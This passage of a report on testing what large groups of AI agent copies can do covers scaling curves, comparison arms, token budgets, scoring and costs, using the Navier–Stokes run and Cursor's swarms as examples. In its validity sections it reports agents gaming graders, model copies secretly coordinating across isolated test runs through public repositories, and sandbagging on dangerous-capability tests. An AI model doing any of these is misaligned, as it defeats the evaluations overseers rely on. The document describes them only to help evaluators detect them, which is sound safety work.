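Other evidence about large groups does not provide a usable curve of performance against group size. The Navier–Stokes group and the agents in the Hugging Face incident were not part of a series of runs at different sizes. Anthropic varied the number of agents in its game-building experiment from 10 to 80, but every group made a bad game. Evaluators therefore have to collect most of the data for an extrapolation themselves.

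### Do parallel copies mainly buy speed?

Some writers think the available results already settle the broad question. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues that running more agents in parallel mostly makes work faster. On his reading of the experiments, gains on harder problems shrink extremely quickly and may stop. He finds that the measured gains are far smaller than those assumed in forecasts of rapidly self-improving AI, both for 100 agents and for a billion. Unless agents become much better at dividing up problems, he doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest ones.

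If Naam is right, evaluators could test most dangerous capabilities with one copy given enough time, and treat a large group as a faster version of it.

The philosopher Toby Ord quantifies a similar view in an analysis summarised in *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026). He treats a group as another way of using tokens. In his example, a team of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each member used half as many as the single agent, so the team could in theory finish in half the time. Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents is equivalent to giving one agent about three to five times as many tokens.

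If the same rate held for each tenfold increase, 1,000 copies would be worth one copy with 27 to 125 times the tokens. With 10 million tokens per copy, the group would match a single copy with between 270 million and 1.25 billion. In AISI's simulated cyberattack, no model finished with fewer than 30 million. So even with severely diminishing returns, a group could have a reasonable chance of success where a single copy with 10 million tokens would fail. The estimate also becomes much less certain as the group grows, because the top of the range is less than twice the bottom for ten copies but almost five times the bottom for 1,000.

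Naam acknowledges that he has less experimental data than he would like and that new evidence could change his conclusion. The controlled experiments described so far support that caution. Google's teams had three or four agents. Li and colleagues tested up to eight agents and Bertalanič and Fortuna up to 30, and both studies used mainly small or older models. Going from 30 agents to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of more than 30 million.

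Another reply is that the best design may change with the number of copies. A performance curve for one design shows only where that design stops improving. An attacker can switch to a better design at any size, so the relevant curve follows the best design at each size, and it can keep rising even if each design eventually levels off.

Better coordination may also raise the returns. Clark expects this and cites the Hugging Face incident as an example of agents achieving more together than the sum of their separate efforts, though nobody measured what a lone agent could have done. Similarly, one of Epoch AI's models of research has a ceiling on how well people, machines and other inputs can work in parallel, but advances in technology can raise it.

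Naam is probably right that adding copies of the same model to a fixed design brings sharply diminishing returns. But testing one copy for a long time is still not enough, because a safety case depends on whether the whole group can succeed, even if the last few hundred copies add little. A group's speed can also be decisive when there is a deadline.

### Where extrapolation fails

A curve can fit the results of small teams very well and still mispredict those of large ones. One reason is a threshold effect. Suppose a break-in requires ten separate pieces of information. The copies divide evenly among the pieces and work independently, and each copy has a 5% chance of finding the piece it looks for.

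| Copies | Average number of pieces found | Chance of finding all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 0.01% |
| 200 | 6.4 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 9.2 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 94% |

Runs with up to 100 copies would almost certainly all fail, so a curve fitted to their success rate would be flat at zero. But the number of pieces found would rise steadily as copies were added. An evaluator who records this partial progress can see that the group is approaching the threshold, at least for tasks whose parts are known in advance.

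Extrapolation also fails when the best design changes with team size. Eight copies can read everything the others write, so a shared conversation may work better than a tree whose planner uses tokens on summaries. With 800 copies, the conversation becomes too long to read, and the tree may work better. An evaluator who tested only the conversation would then be extrapolating from the wrong design. According to Anthropic, current agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must work as peers. Designs based on these two relationships could therefore scale quite differently.

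A group that organises itself may change its design without the evaluator's help. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did this when their main list of messages became too long. A pilot with five copies would never have produced a list that long, so it would not have shown whether the copies could solve the problem.

A new model generation can make an old curve useless. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) writes that he had expected people to have to organise agents carefully, much as they would build a company. He now thinks he was wrong, because newer models can learn to organise the work themselves. Google's formula for choosing a design also failed on newer models.

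The direction of the change is hard to predict. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, only the large models gained from working in teams. But Bertalanič and Fortuna found that debating agents gave less varied answers when the model was larger. On GSM-Hard, c rose from 0.57 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 0.77 for the 32-billion one, which lowered the ceiling on effective size from about 1.8 to 1.3. An evaluator should therefore run a new pilot for each model version, including versions with extra training in teamwork.

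Tasks that are too easy can make extra copies look useless. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone answered 97% of 200 questions from MMLU-Hard, a multiple-choice test, so a team could have improved on at most six. Bertalanič and Fortuna did not test teams of this model because their law predicted almost no gain in effective size. That may be a sensible way to save money when studying the law, but an evaluator who ran the teams and got a flat curve would learn almost nothing about harder tasks, such as finding a new way into a network.

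### A protocol for extrapolating

Given these problems, one way to estimate what roughly 1,000 copies can do is to run the same configuration with 1, 4, 16 and 64 copies. Everything except the number of copies stays fixed, including the number of tokens each copy can use, so the total token budget grows with the group. Each design that is still a serious candidate needs its own series of runs.

Increasing group size by a constant ratio is more informative than increasing it by a constant amount. Each fourfold step shows the effect of quadrupling a group, which is the same proportional change as going from 256 to 1,024 copies. Groups of 1, 4, 16 and 64 also cover a much wider range than groups of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and use less compute. The smallest groups use so little compute that they can be run several times, which shows how much the results vary by chance.

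The evaluator then fits several curves that make different assumptions about how scores will change in larger groups. Suppose the groups solve 10%, 18%, 25% and 31% of the tasks. The table compares three curves fitted to these made-up scores. The first rises by the same number of percentage points at every fourfold step. The second rises by less at each step, with the gains shrinking by a constant proportion. The third is S-shaped and eventually approaches 100%.

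| Copies | Measured | Constant gain | Shrinking gain | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11% | 10% | 11% |
| 4 | 18% | 18% | 18% | 16% |
| 16 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 24% |
| 64 | 31% | 32% | 31% | 33% |
| 256 | – | 39% | 36% | 44% |
| 1,024 | – | 46% | 41% | 55% |

All three curves stay within two percentage points of the measured scores, so the pilot gives little reason to choose between them. Curves with fewer parameters than group sizes are preferable, because otherwise even a perfect fit is weak evidence for the curve. If scores fall at the larger sizes, the evaluator should add a curve that can fall and look for a better design.

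The evaluator should then register a prediction for 256 copies before running them. The record should include the design, the tasks, the scoring method, the candidate curves, each curve's prediction and how large an error would rule a curve out. Without this record, it is too easy to see the result and then pick a curve that happens to fit it.

A single larger run on the whole set of tasks then tests the prediction. Suppose 256 copies solve 37% of 400 tasks. If the tasks are equally hard, chance would usually move the score by no more than about five points either way. The result is therefore strong evidence against the S-shaped curve, which predicted 44%, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two. With only 100 tasks, chance could move the score by nine or ten points, and the evaluator couldn't rule out any of the three curves.

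If the score falls outside every curve's predicted range, the evaluator has no sound prediction for 1,024 copies. The transcripts may show why. For example, the copies may have switched to another way of organising themselves or used most of their tokens reading messages. If a curve correctly predicts the score after this fourfold increase, that is reasonable support for using it to predict the result of another fourfold increase, to 1,024 copies, but much weaker support for using it to predict the result at 10,000.

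The last step is to refit the surviving curves to all five results and calculate an interval. With the made-up scores, the constant-gains curve predicts 44% for 1,024 copies and the shrinking-gains curve predicts 42%. To estimate the uncertainty within each curve, the evaluator can draw a new set of tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and refit the curve. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how much the prediction depends on which tasks were in the test. Bertalanič and Fortuna used this method, called bootstrapping, for their predictions. Drawing whole tasks instead of individual copies' answers is important because copies working on the same task tend to make the same mistakes.

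Bootstrapping does not account for the possibility that the curve itself is wrong. Even with a single curve, predictions for much larger teams can be very uncertain. For the agents that rechecked their own answers on GSM-Hard, the estimate of β ranged from 0.22 to 0.29. If the law still holds and c is fixed at 0.34, a team of 1,000 would have an effective size between 13 and 21.

The reported interval should therefore run from the lowest to the highest value allowed by any curve that has not been ruled out. If each of the two curves in the example is uncertain by six percentage points either way, the interval is 36% to 50%. An inability argument has to hold even if the true success rate is 50%. If the developer cannot accept a rate that high, the evaluator has to run the thousand copies or find another argument.

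## What tasks, comparisons and scores does such a test need?

Evaluators need to choose the tasks, comparison runs and scores before running large tests. A curve fitted to results from groups of 4, 16 and 64 copies is of little use if the tasks were too easy, or if the larger groups did better only because they had more tokens.

### Choosing the tasks

A task can show what extra copies add only if a single copy nearly always fails it. An evaluator can find such tasks by running one copy on a large pool and keeping the tasks it fails, but must then run a single copy again on those tasks. Suppose a copy has a 30% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. The first copy fails about 70 of them. A second copy would solve about 21 of those 70, because the first was just unlucky on them. If the evaluator compared a group with the first copy's score of zero on the 70 tasks, those 21 successes would look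 like a benefit of the group.

The evaluator also needs to know how far copies can divide the task. This depends on the total amount of work and on the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. If a break-in takes one copy 100 hours and the longest chain takes 20 of those hours, a group can be at most five times as fast, however large it is. An evaluator who builds the test network can increase the total work by adding machines to search, and can lengthen the chain by adding steps between the weakness and the protected file.

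A test can also divide information among the copies. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a proposal for comparing groups with single agents fairly, proves that if all copies start with the same information and have no tools, their messages cannot add any information about the answer. Discussion may still help by making the copies reason for longer, but a single copy could use the same number of tokens to do that. In a real break-in, copies on different machines see different files, so a test that shows every copy the same files leaves out one of the main reasons to communicate.

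Work that is easy to divide can still be hard to do together. *CooperBench* (2026) gives each of two agents a software feature to build, and the features may conflict. Pairs based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of one agent that built both features. Models newer than these 2025 ones may cooperate better, but the evaluator should still confirm that a division works.

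The tasks should be ones that a program can grade, and the copies should not have access to that program. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), agents work in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment), and the grader runs outside it and recomputes the right answers from hidden data. This separation matters even more when copies can communicate, because one copy that finds the answers can pass them to all the others.

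Finally, the task should resemble the harm in question. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) comes fairly close for cyberattacks. It gives agents common attack tools and realistic networks. Agents have two hours per task, with up to 150 steps to break into a website and up to 500 to move through a network's internal machines. The tasks would suit a test of many copies, but these limits would need to change because they apply to one agent.

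Three kinds of task that evaluators might use differ a good deal on these counts:

| | Finding software flaws | Large software projects | Open research problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one copy fail? | Not always, so the test needs hard targets | Usually, if the project is large enough | Nearly always |
| Can copies divide the work? | Easily, by file or program | Partly, because the parts must fit together | Hard to know in advance |
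| Can a program check the result? | Yes for a crash, but severity needs human review | Mostly, with hidden tests | Yes for formal proofs, slowly for laboratory work |
| How close is it to the harm? | One part of a cyberattack | Indirect | Close, if the problem comes from a dangerous field |

Finding flaws is the most convenient task, but it is a poor test of cooperation because the copies barely need each other to do it. Software projects test cooperation well, but a group that fails to build a good program might still be able to attack a network. An open research problem gives strong evidence if the copies solve it, as in the Navier–Stokes run. If they fail, the problem may have been impossible, and once someone publishes a solution, the problem is no longer a fair test. For a claim about cyberattacks, the main task should probably be attacking a simulated network that requires both a wide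 search and a long chain of steps.

Few existing tests of groups resemble a serious harm. An undated student project, *Survey of Multi Agent LLM Evaluations*, searched the first 500 results on Google Scholar and followed up references and suggestions from colleagues. It found 32 papers with tests in which several agents interact. Of these, 26 measured failures to coordinate among agents with the same goal, and five measured collusion, all through party games. Three papers covered persuasion, one covered autonomy, one covered AI research, and none covered cyberattacks or biological weapons. Even the persuasion tests included the board game Avalon, whose rules encourage players to deceive each other.

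The survey is limited because one person collected the data, an AI model did the first round of screening, and its newest sources are from 2025. But the gap remained in August 2026. According to Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the reports developers publish with new models contained almost no tests of groups.

### Four arms and what separates them

Take a test with 200 copies, two billion tokens and a limit of 48 hours. To find out where the group's performance comes from, the evaluator needs to run the same tasks in four ways, called arms:

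| Arm | Copies | Total tokens | Time limit | Made-up score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long run | 1 | 2 billion | None | 12% |
| Isolated | 200, with the best result selected | 2 billion | 48 hours | 20% |
| Communicating | 200 | 2 billion, including messages | 48 hours | 31% |
| Equal time | 1 | As many as it can use | 48 hours | 5% |

Each difference between two arms answers a separate question:

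- The communicating copies beat the isolated ones by 11 percentage points. This is what the copies gain from dividing the work and sharing findings.
- The isolated copies beat the long run by 8 points, so many fresh starts are better here than one continuous effort.
- The communicating copies beat the long run by 19 points, which is evidence of reach, not just speed.
- The communicating copies beat the equal-time copy by 26 points. Someone with a 48-hour deadline would gain this much by using the group, partly from the extra tokens it can use in that time.
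- The long run beats the equal-time copy by 7 points, which is what one copy gains from more time and tokens.

If a test has no isolated arm, in which copies work without communicating, communication can easily look useful when it is not. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies, many of which had compared a team with a single answer from one model. In 123 cases, the team beat the single answer and the study also reported a vote among several independent answers. The team's lead disappeared in 53 of these cases when it was compared with the vote instead. Most of those leads were already small enough to be noise, and six of the nine studies were designed to question the value of teams, so the proportion may differ in other studies.

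The same rule has to decide which answers count for the isolated and communicating copies. If the isolated copies get credit when any of the 200 succeeds, but the communicating copies must agree on one final answer, the comparison favours isolation. If the test is meant to show that the copies cannot do a task, a success by any copy should count in both arms, and the evaluator can score final answers separately. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that a model that reads all the isolated answers before choosing one is already combining information from several copies. A fixed rule, such as a vote or an automatic checker, keeps the arms distinct.

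The long run by a single copy is often the hardest part of the test to complete. At 100 tokens per second, one copy would need more than seven months to write two billion tokens, though it would take less time if it read most of them instead. If its score stops rising early, the evaluator can reasonably end the run. If the score is still rising, the fair comparison is with a group that used only as many tokens as the single copy has used so far.

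### What counts as an equal budget?

Messages can use most of a group's tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for a debate in which every agent reads the others' latest messages. With K agents and T rounds, the debate uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent answers, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one question and answer. If questions and answers are equally long, r is 0.5. Five agents debating for three rounds then use as many tokens as 35 independent answers. For 200 agents the figure is 40,400, so comparing them with 200 independent answers would give the debaters about 200 times the budget.

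Token budgets rarely match exactly, so the evaluator should make sure any mismatch works against the conclusion. The isolated copies should get at least as many tokens as the communicating ones if the evaluator wants to show that communication helps, and no more than them if the evaluator wants to show that it does not.

Whether a team beats one agent can also depend on what the evaluator holds equal. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compares the two with equal numbers of model calls, and then with equal numbers of attempts at the task. With equal calls, the team had no clear advantage. With equal attempts, the team used two to three times as much computing, but both solved 73.9% of tasks. A result that holds under both comparisons is more convincing because it doesn't depend on which budget the evaluator chose.

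Models may also leave much of their budget unused. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to use up to 10,000 tokens of reasoning on each question, but its reported use was about 1,270. They considered the reported counts too unreliable to match, so they compared systems by requested budget. For a long safety test, the evaluator should record both the requested budget and the reported use, and the scaffold should prompt a copy that stops early to keep trying. Otherwise the long run may fail because the copy stopped too soon. Comparing the arms at several budgets also helps. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reports that, in Tran and Kiela's data, multi-agent systems had an advantage at 100 tokens but a disadvantage at 500.

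Comparing systems at equal time can give very different results from comparing them at equal tokens. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) had agents write cookiecutter, a program with 375 tests. An agent working sequentially passed 59 tests on average in 71 minutes for $1.80, while a Claude Code agent team passed about 16 in under six minutes for $0.21. These figures don't show whether the sequential agent had passed more or fewer than 16 tests by the six-minute mark, so finding out which does better in the same time would require running both with the same time limit.

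### Did the messages themselves help?

Copies that communicate might do better because of the information they exchange, or because reading any message makes them reconsider. A placebo arm can separate these two explanations. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tried this with five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, choosing among four candidates. Each copy saw four shared facts that favoured a wrong candidate and two of six other facts that favoured the right one. In the placebo arm, the copies read messages from discussions of other questions.

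| Set-up | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Vote among 30 independent answers, with split facts | 1.0% |
| Debate, with split facts | 18.2% |
| Placebo messages, with split facts | 24.8% |
| One copy with all the facts | 92.5% |

The placebo shows that debate's large lead over voting, with almost the same number of tokens, need not come from sharing useful facts, because irrelevant messages did at least as well. Random guessing would have scored 25%. The debaters were mostly reinforcing each other's mistake. When all four others named the wrong candidate, a copy that agreed with them changed its answer only 4% of the time, compared with 63% under the placebo. The placebo arm used 48% more tokens, so its comparison with debate is not exact. The last row is also a useful control, because it shows that the model could do the task but failed to pool the facts.

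Other variants can show which part of an orchestration design is helping. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) compares agents that do not coordinate, agents that receive a warning when their changes conflict, and agents whose work a planner has divided in advance. It scores them on whether their code works after an actual merge. An evaluator with a limited budget can run such variants with small groups and run only the four main arms at full size.

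### Which scores to keep

The most important score is the share of tasks that each set-up solves, but small differences in it are weak evidence that one set-up is better. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, tested ways for agents to read a shared record of past failures. On the first attempt the record was still empty, so all the set-ups should have performed alike. Yet one beat another by 18 percentage points on 100 customer-service tasks, then trailed it by 3 when the researchers repeated the comparison. They note that seven of ten recently published gains from coordination are smaller than the differences they saw between equivalent set-ups. Some of those gains may still be real, since they came from other models and tasks, but evaluators need repeated runs to tell.

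Kaliyev and Maryanskyy recommend a separate score for attempts that coordination could have affected, such as those where the shared record already contained something. Otherwise, many irrelevant attempts could hide a real effect. The comparison should still use the same tasks in both arms. Copies tend to ask for help on the tasks they find hardest, so comparing tasks that had messages with tasks that had none would make communication look harmful.

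When every arm fails the whole task, milestones can show how close each came. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) divides each of ten university software projects into six to eight modules and 30 to 45 weighted requirements, worth 100 points in total. It also records time and tokens, which shows whether a failed team spent its time coding, coordinating, waiting or repairing a bad merge. For an attack, each milestone should be something the attacker needs. The evaluator should report which milestones the copies reached as well as the total, because a group that completes nine of ten steps may need only a lucky retry to succeed, or it may lack a skill the attack requires.

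The test should measure time from the start until the first success, including time that copies spend waiting for each other. Adding up every copy's working time measures computing used, not elapsed time. Token counts don't measure elapsed time either. In the *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens on average as multi-agent runs, but runs that needed several agents took the longest. The two groups had different tasks, so the token figures do not show that teams use fewer tokens for the same work.

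To calculate tokens per success, the evaluator divides all the tokens used, including those from failed runs, by the number of successes. If 100 runs use 50 million tokens each and 20 succeed, each success takes 250 million tokens on average. Counting only the successful runs would give 50 million, which is far too low for someone who can't know in advance which runs will succeed. If none succeed, the evaluator can only report that 5 billion tokens produced no success.

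The rate of duplicated work helps explain a poor score. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) defines this rate as the share of completed work that repeats a teammate's task. When coding agents could see shared records of who was doing what, the rate fell from 78% to zero, and the number of different tasks finished per round more than tripled. If a group of 200 fails with 78% duplication, the evaluator should fix the design before concluding anything about the model. Useful repetition, such as a second copy confirming a finding, should be counted separately.

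A low duplication rate can also mean that copies are avoiding each other, as some of the game-building agents did. Anthropic measured this by the share of each agent's files that other agents had written.

### When splitting the work changes the question

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) shows that a test can easily measure something other than what was intended. Gringras tested whether six models would flatter users, rely on stereotypes, repeat common misconceptions or refuse harmless requests. Each model answered questions in four set-ups: directly, after reasoning in several steps, with a second copy as critic, and through map-reduce. In map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, separate calls work on the parts, and a final call combines the results. This produced 62,808 graded answers.

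Models gave safe answers 72.8% of the time when asked directly and 65.5% of the time with map-reduce. The rates for the other two set-ups were within one percentage point of the direct rate. At first glance, splitting up the work seems to make models less safe.

Much of the drop had a simpler cause. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and Gringras traced what happened to them in 450 cases. The answer options reached at most 4% of the calls that worked on the parts. Those calls were answering an open question, and the final call then had to turn their work into a choice of letter. When Gringras passed the options along, most models recovered much of what they had lost:

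| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of the drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 75.0% | 87.5% | 89% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 79.5% | 61.5% | 74.5% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 45.9% | 65.5% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.2% | 67.7% | 73.5% | 40% |

A separate experiment asked the same questions in both formats. The open format raised the safety scores by 6 to 20 percentage points. On stereotypes, for example, the score rose from 83.0% to 99.2%, largely because models could explain that a passage did not contain enough information. On ordinary factual questions, the open format lowered scores by 9 points. An evaluator therefore cannot apply one fixed correction to every test.

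The format clearly accounts for some of the drop, but it is less clear how much comes from splitting the work itself. The table leaves 11% to 60% of the drop unexplained, depending on the model. But in the experiment with both formats, map-reduce made almost no difference within either one, which is hard to reconcile with the large unexplained share for GPT-5.2.

The same thing could happen in a test of dangerous capabilities. A planner that writes assignments for 200 workers might leave out a file, a hint or the condition for success, and the group would fail because the workers never had the full task. The evaluator can check what each worker received and run a version in which every worker also gets the original instructions. It also helps to include some tasks that one copy solves easily, because if the group fails those, the scaffold is probably at fault.

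### Checking that the results mean what they seem to

The comparison between arms is invalid if copies that are supposed to be isolated are in contact, as some were before the Hugging Face incident. Anderson describes another case, where copies of Mythos 5 coordinated across AISI's test runs through public code repositories. Each copy should have its own accounts and storage, with nothing left over from earlier runs. The evaluator can also put a different random string in each copy's environment and search every other copy's record for it. A match proves contact, but the search can miss copies that exchanged ideas without copying the string.

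Every task also needs to be possible. The best proof is a working solution that someone has run in the same environment with the same tools. If 35 of 100 tasks are impossible, a group that solves 39 scores 39%, even though it solved 60% of the possible ones. Open research problems have no known solution to run, so their results belong in a separate list.

Someone then has to read the records of the runs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) explains that scores can be too high if agents find the answers or exploit the grader, and too low if their tools are broken. In many evaluations, errors in using tools account for more than half of the failed tasks. Gringras read the answers next to their scores in his own work and found that a faulty text-matching rule had created a false gap of 48 percentage points.

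Thousands of copies produce more output than anyone can read, so after checking the rare successes, the evaluator can read a random sample of failures from each arm. If broken tools caused none of 60 randomly chosen failures in an arm, the evaluator can be 95% confident that they caused less than about 5% of all failures in that arm.

A test needs a separate score for successes that break the rules. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* grades correctness and rule-breaking separately, because a run can involve both. If a copy steals the answer to a chemistry problem, its success is not evidence that it can do chemistry. But if it had to break into a protected server to get the answer, that is evidence of hacking ability, and any argument that the model is unable to carry out cyberattacks has to take it into account.

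Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is the hardest problem to detect. Grey and Segerie report that researchers have made models do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while still scoring normally on general tests. Running more copies does not protect against this, because the copies have the same weights and may all hold back in the same way. Warning signs include a model doing much worse on dangerous tasks than on harmless ones that need the same skills, or copies giving up with most of their budget unused. Refusals need a separate count, because a copy that declines a task has not shown that it would fail.

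## What does a trial cost, and how can it be made affordable?

A full test needs pilots at several sizes, comparison runs, repeats and people to read the records. A single large run can cost anywhere from about a thousand dollars to many millions, so evaluators need an estimate before they choose a design.

### A cost formula

The cost of one run is roughly

N × h × (w × p_out + r × p_in + m) + review,

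where N is the number of copies and h is how many hours each one works. In an hour, a copy writes w tokens at price p_out and reads r tokens at price p_in, and its computing environment costs m. The trial costs the sum of all its runs, including repeats, plus staff time for building tasks and tuning designs.

Input costs are the easiest to underestimate because agent software usually resends the whole history of the job to the model at every step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, half of them written by the model. After 100 steps, the model has written 50,000 tokens and read about five million. OpenAI's price page for GPT-6 Astra lists $50 per million output tokens and $10 per million input tokens, so the writing costs $2.50 and the reading about $50. Providers charge much less for recently processed text that they have cached, in this case $1 per million tokens. Caching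 reduces the reading cost to about $6, including the storage fee, but this is still more than twice the cost of the writing.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found that input made up most of the cost, even with caching, when eight models repaired real software faults.

An evaluator can measure w and r in a pilot. Token use varies from run to run, but usually not enough to make the estimate useless. Bai and colleagues found that it differed by up to 30 times between runs of the same task, though the most expensive of four runs typically cost only about twice as much as the cheapest. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a typical spread of 1.34 times and concludes that a cheap sample can predict the distribution of costs. Most of this variation averages out across a thousand isolated copies. It may not average out among copies that work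 together, because one bad decision can waste the whole group's tokens.

The pilot needs to use hard tasks, because failure is expensive. On tasks that every model failed, GPT-5 used up to half a million more tokens than on tasks that every model solved, and Kimi-K2 used about two million more. Models' predictions of their own token use are a poor substitute for a pilot. Bai and colleagues found that these predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use and were consistently too low.

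### What did the Navier–Stokes run cost?

OpenAI reports about 130 billion output tokens for the Navier–Stokes work, or 13 million for each of roughly 10,000 copies. Over 88 hours, that is about 148,000 tokens per copy per hour. Simon Willison, who writes a blog about language models, estimated that the 300 billion output tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, which is $50 per million. The formula then gives

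10,000 copies × 88 hours × 148,000 tokens per hour × $50 per million tokens ≈ $6.5 million.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. The two figures agree only loosely. As Willison points out, nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run. It may cost more than Astra, but OpenAI presumably pays less for computing than it charges customers.

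The estimate also leaves out the cost of input. In a smaller project, described in Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents read two billion tokens and wrote 140 million, a ratio of about 14 to 1. At that ratio, the Navier–Stokes copies would have read 1.9 trillion tokens. This would add $1.9 million if all of the input came from the cache and $19 million if none did, bringing the total to between $8 million and $25 million. The true ratio was probably lower, because agents writing software keep rereading files and test results, while agents doing mathematics can reason for a long time between messages.

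The cost also depends on how many copies read each message. If the 2.7 million messages averaged 500 tokens and ten copies read each one, the first reading would cost about $135,000 at Astra's full input price. If all 10,000 copies had read every message, it would have cost $135 million.

Computing environments are cheap by comparison unless each copy needs special hardware. The run took up to 880,000 copy-hours, which would cost $88,000 at ten cents an hour for a simple virtual machine. If every copy had needed its own H100, a powerful AI chip, the environments would have cost $2.2 million at the $2.50 an hour used in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

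The estimate also omits staff time and probably the 17 hours of formal checking. It covers only the problem OpenAI chose to concentrate on. Someone who didn't know in advance which problem would be solved would have to count the whole $15 million.

For planning, the cost per copy-hour is more useful than the total. The Navier–Stokes run cost $7.40 per copy-hour in output alone. Carlini's agents cost just under $20,000 over two weeks, or about $3.70 per copy-hour if all 16 ran without a break. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes a third project, in which 64 copies of an early version of Fable 5 did most of the rewriting of a large program in 11 days for about $165,000, or $9.80 per copy-hour. These runs used different models and did different work, so $7 is only a rough middle value. At that rate, 1,000 copies working for 48 hours would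 cost $336,000.

### What Cursor paid for its swarms

Cursor, which makes programming tools, published unusually detailed costs in July 2026. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes swarms that rebuilt the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, without its source code or internet access. Planner agents divided the work and worker agents wrote the code. Cursor graded the results with millions of database queries that the agents had never seen.

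| Planner | Workers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Opus 4.8, with no second model | – | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Fable 5, with no second model | – | $20,057 |

The four swarms with named planners and workers scored between 73% and 85% after four hours, and all later reached 100%. The most expensive of these four cost eight times as much as the cheapest for much the same result. Cursor graded the other two runs only informally.

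Most of the difference came from the workers, which used at least 69% of the tokens in every run and usually more than 90%. GPT-5.5 workers cost $9,373, while the Composer workers directed by Opus cost $411. A cheap planner does not guarantee a cheap run. Fable 5's planning cost slightly less than Opus's, but its workers used several times as many tokens.

The Decoder reports that the Opus and Composer swarm used 2.6 billion tokens and GPT-5.5 used 14.7 billion. The GPT-5.5 run therefore cost about 72 cents per million tokens, far below the usual price of output from a leading model, probably because most of the tokens were cached input. An evaluator can divide a pilot's total bill by its total tokens to get a similar average price, then use it to budget for a larger group without estimating input and output separately, as long as the larger group will read and write in similar proportions.

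The orchestration design also affected the cost. An older version of Cursor's swarm, running Grok 4.5, made 68,000 changes to the code in about two hours, roughly 70 times the pace of the new version. Much of this work was wasted because agents kept making conflicting changes to the same files. The run had more than 70,000 conflicts when Cursor paused it.

Cursor wanted to use the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model fell into runaway loops and there was no time to adjust the prompts, so Lin went back to GPT-5.5. A safety evaluator can't switch to an older model, because the new one is what needs testing. The budget has to cover tuning and some runs that fail before the tuning works.

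### What does it cost to read the records?

Reviewing transcripts can be a major cost. In the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 in free model credits to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, or around $300 each. At that rate, reviewing one transcript from each of the 10,000 copies in the Navier–Stokes run would cost about $3 million, nearly half the estimated cost of the run's output.

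A routine test should need less review. The investigators had to reconstruct an unexpected series of events, and they returned twice as OpenAI supplied more data. Having a model read a 13-million-token record once would cost $130 at Astra's input price, or $26 with GPT-6 Sol, for which OpenAI charges a fifth as much. But a single reading by a cheaper model will probably miss more, and even the $400,000 review contained mistakes.

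The time people spend on a trial is harder to reduce. The AI agents in that investigation produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check in six days. Buying more model credits would have produced more pages without giving anyone more time to read them.

Automatic grading can also cost more than the work it grades. On PaperBench, where agents replicate research papers, one agent's attempt at a paper cost about $400. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the grading at $66 per paper with a small model and about $830 with a stronger one.

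### Why five failures prove little

Suppose an evaluator runs the whole group five times on the same task and the group fails every time. If its true success rate were 45%, the chance of five failures in a row would be 0.55^5, or about 5%. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 45%. In general, after n failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

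| Failed runs in a row | Upper limit on success rate | Cost at $336,000 per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | $0.3 million |
| 5 | 45% | $1.7 million |
| 20 | 14% | $6.7 million |
| 59 | 5% | $20 million |
| 299 | 1% | $100 million |

A thousand copies in one group still count as one run here. More copies may raise the group's chance of success, but the evaluator can't tell from one run how much that success depended on luck.

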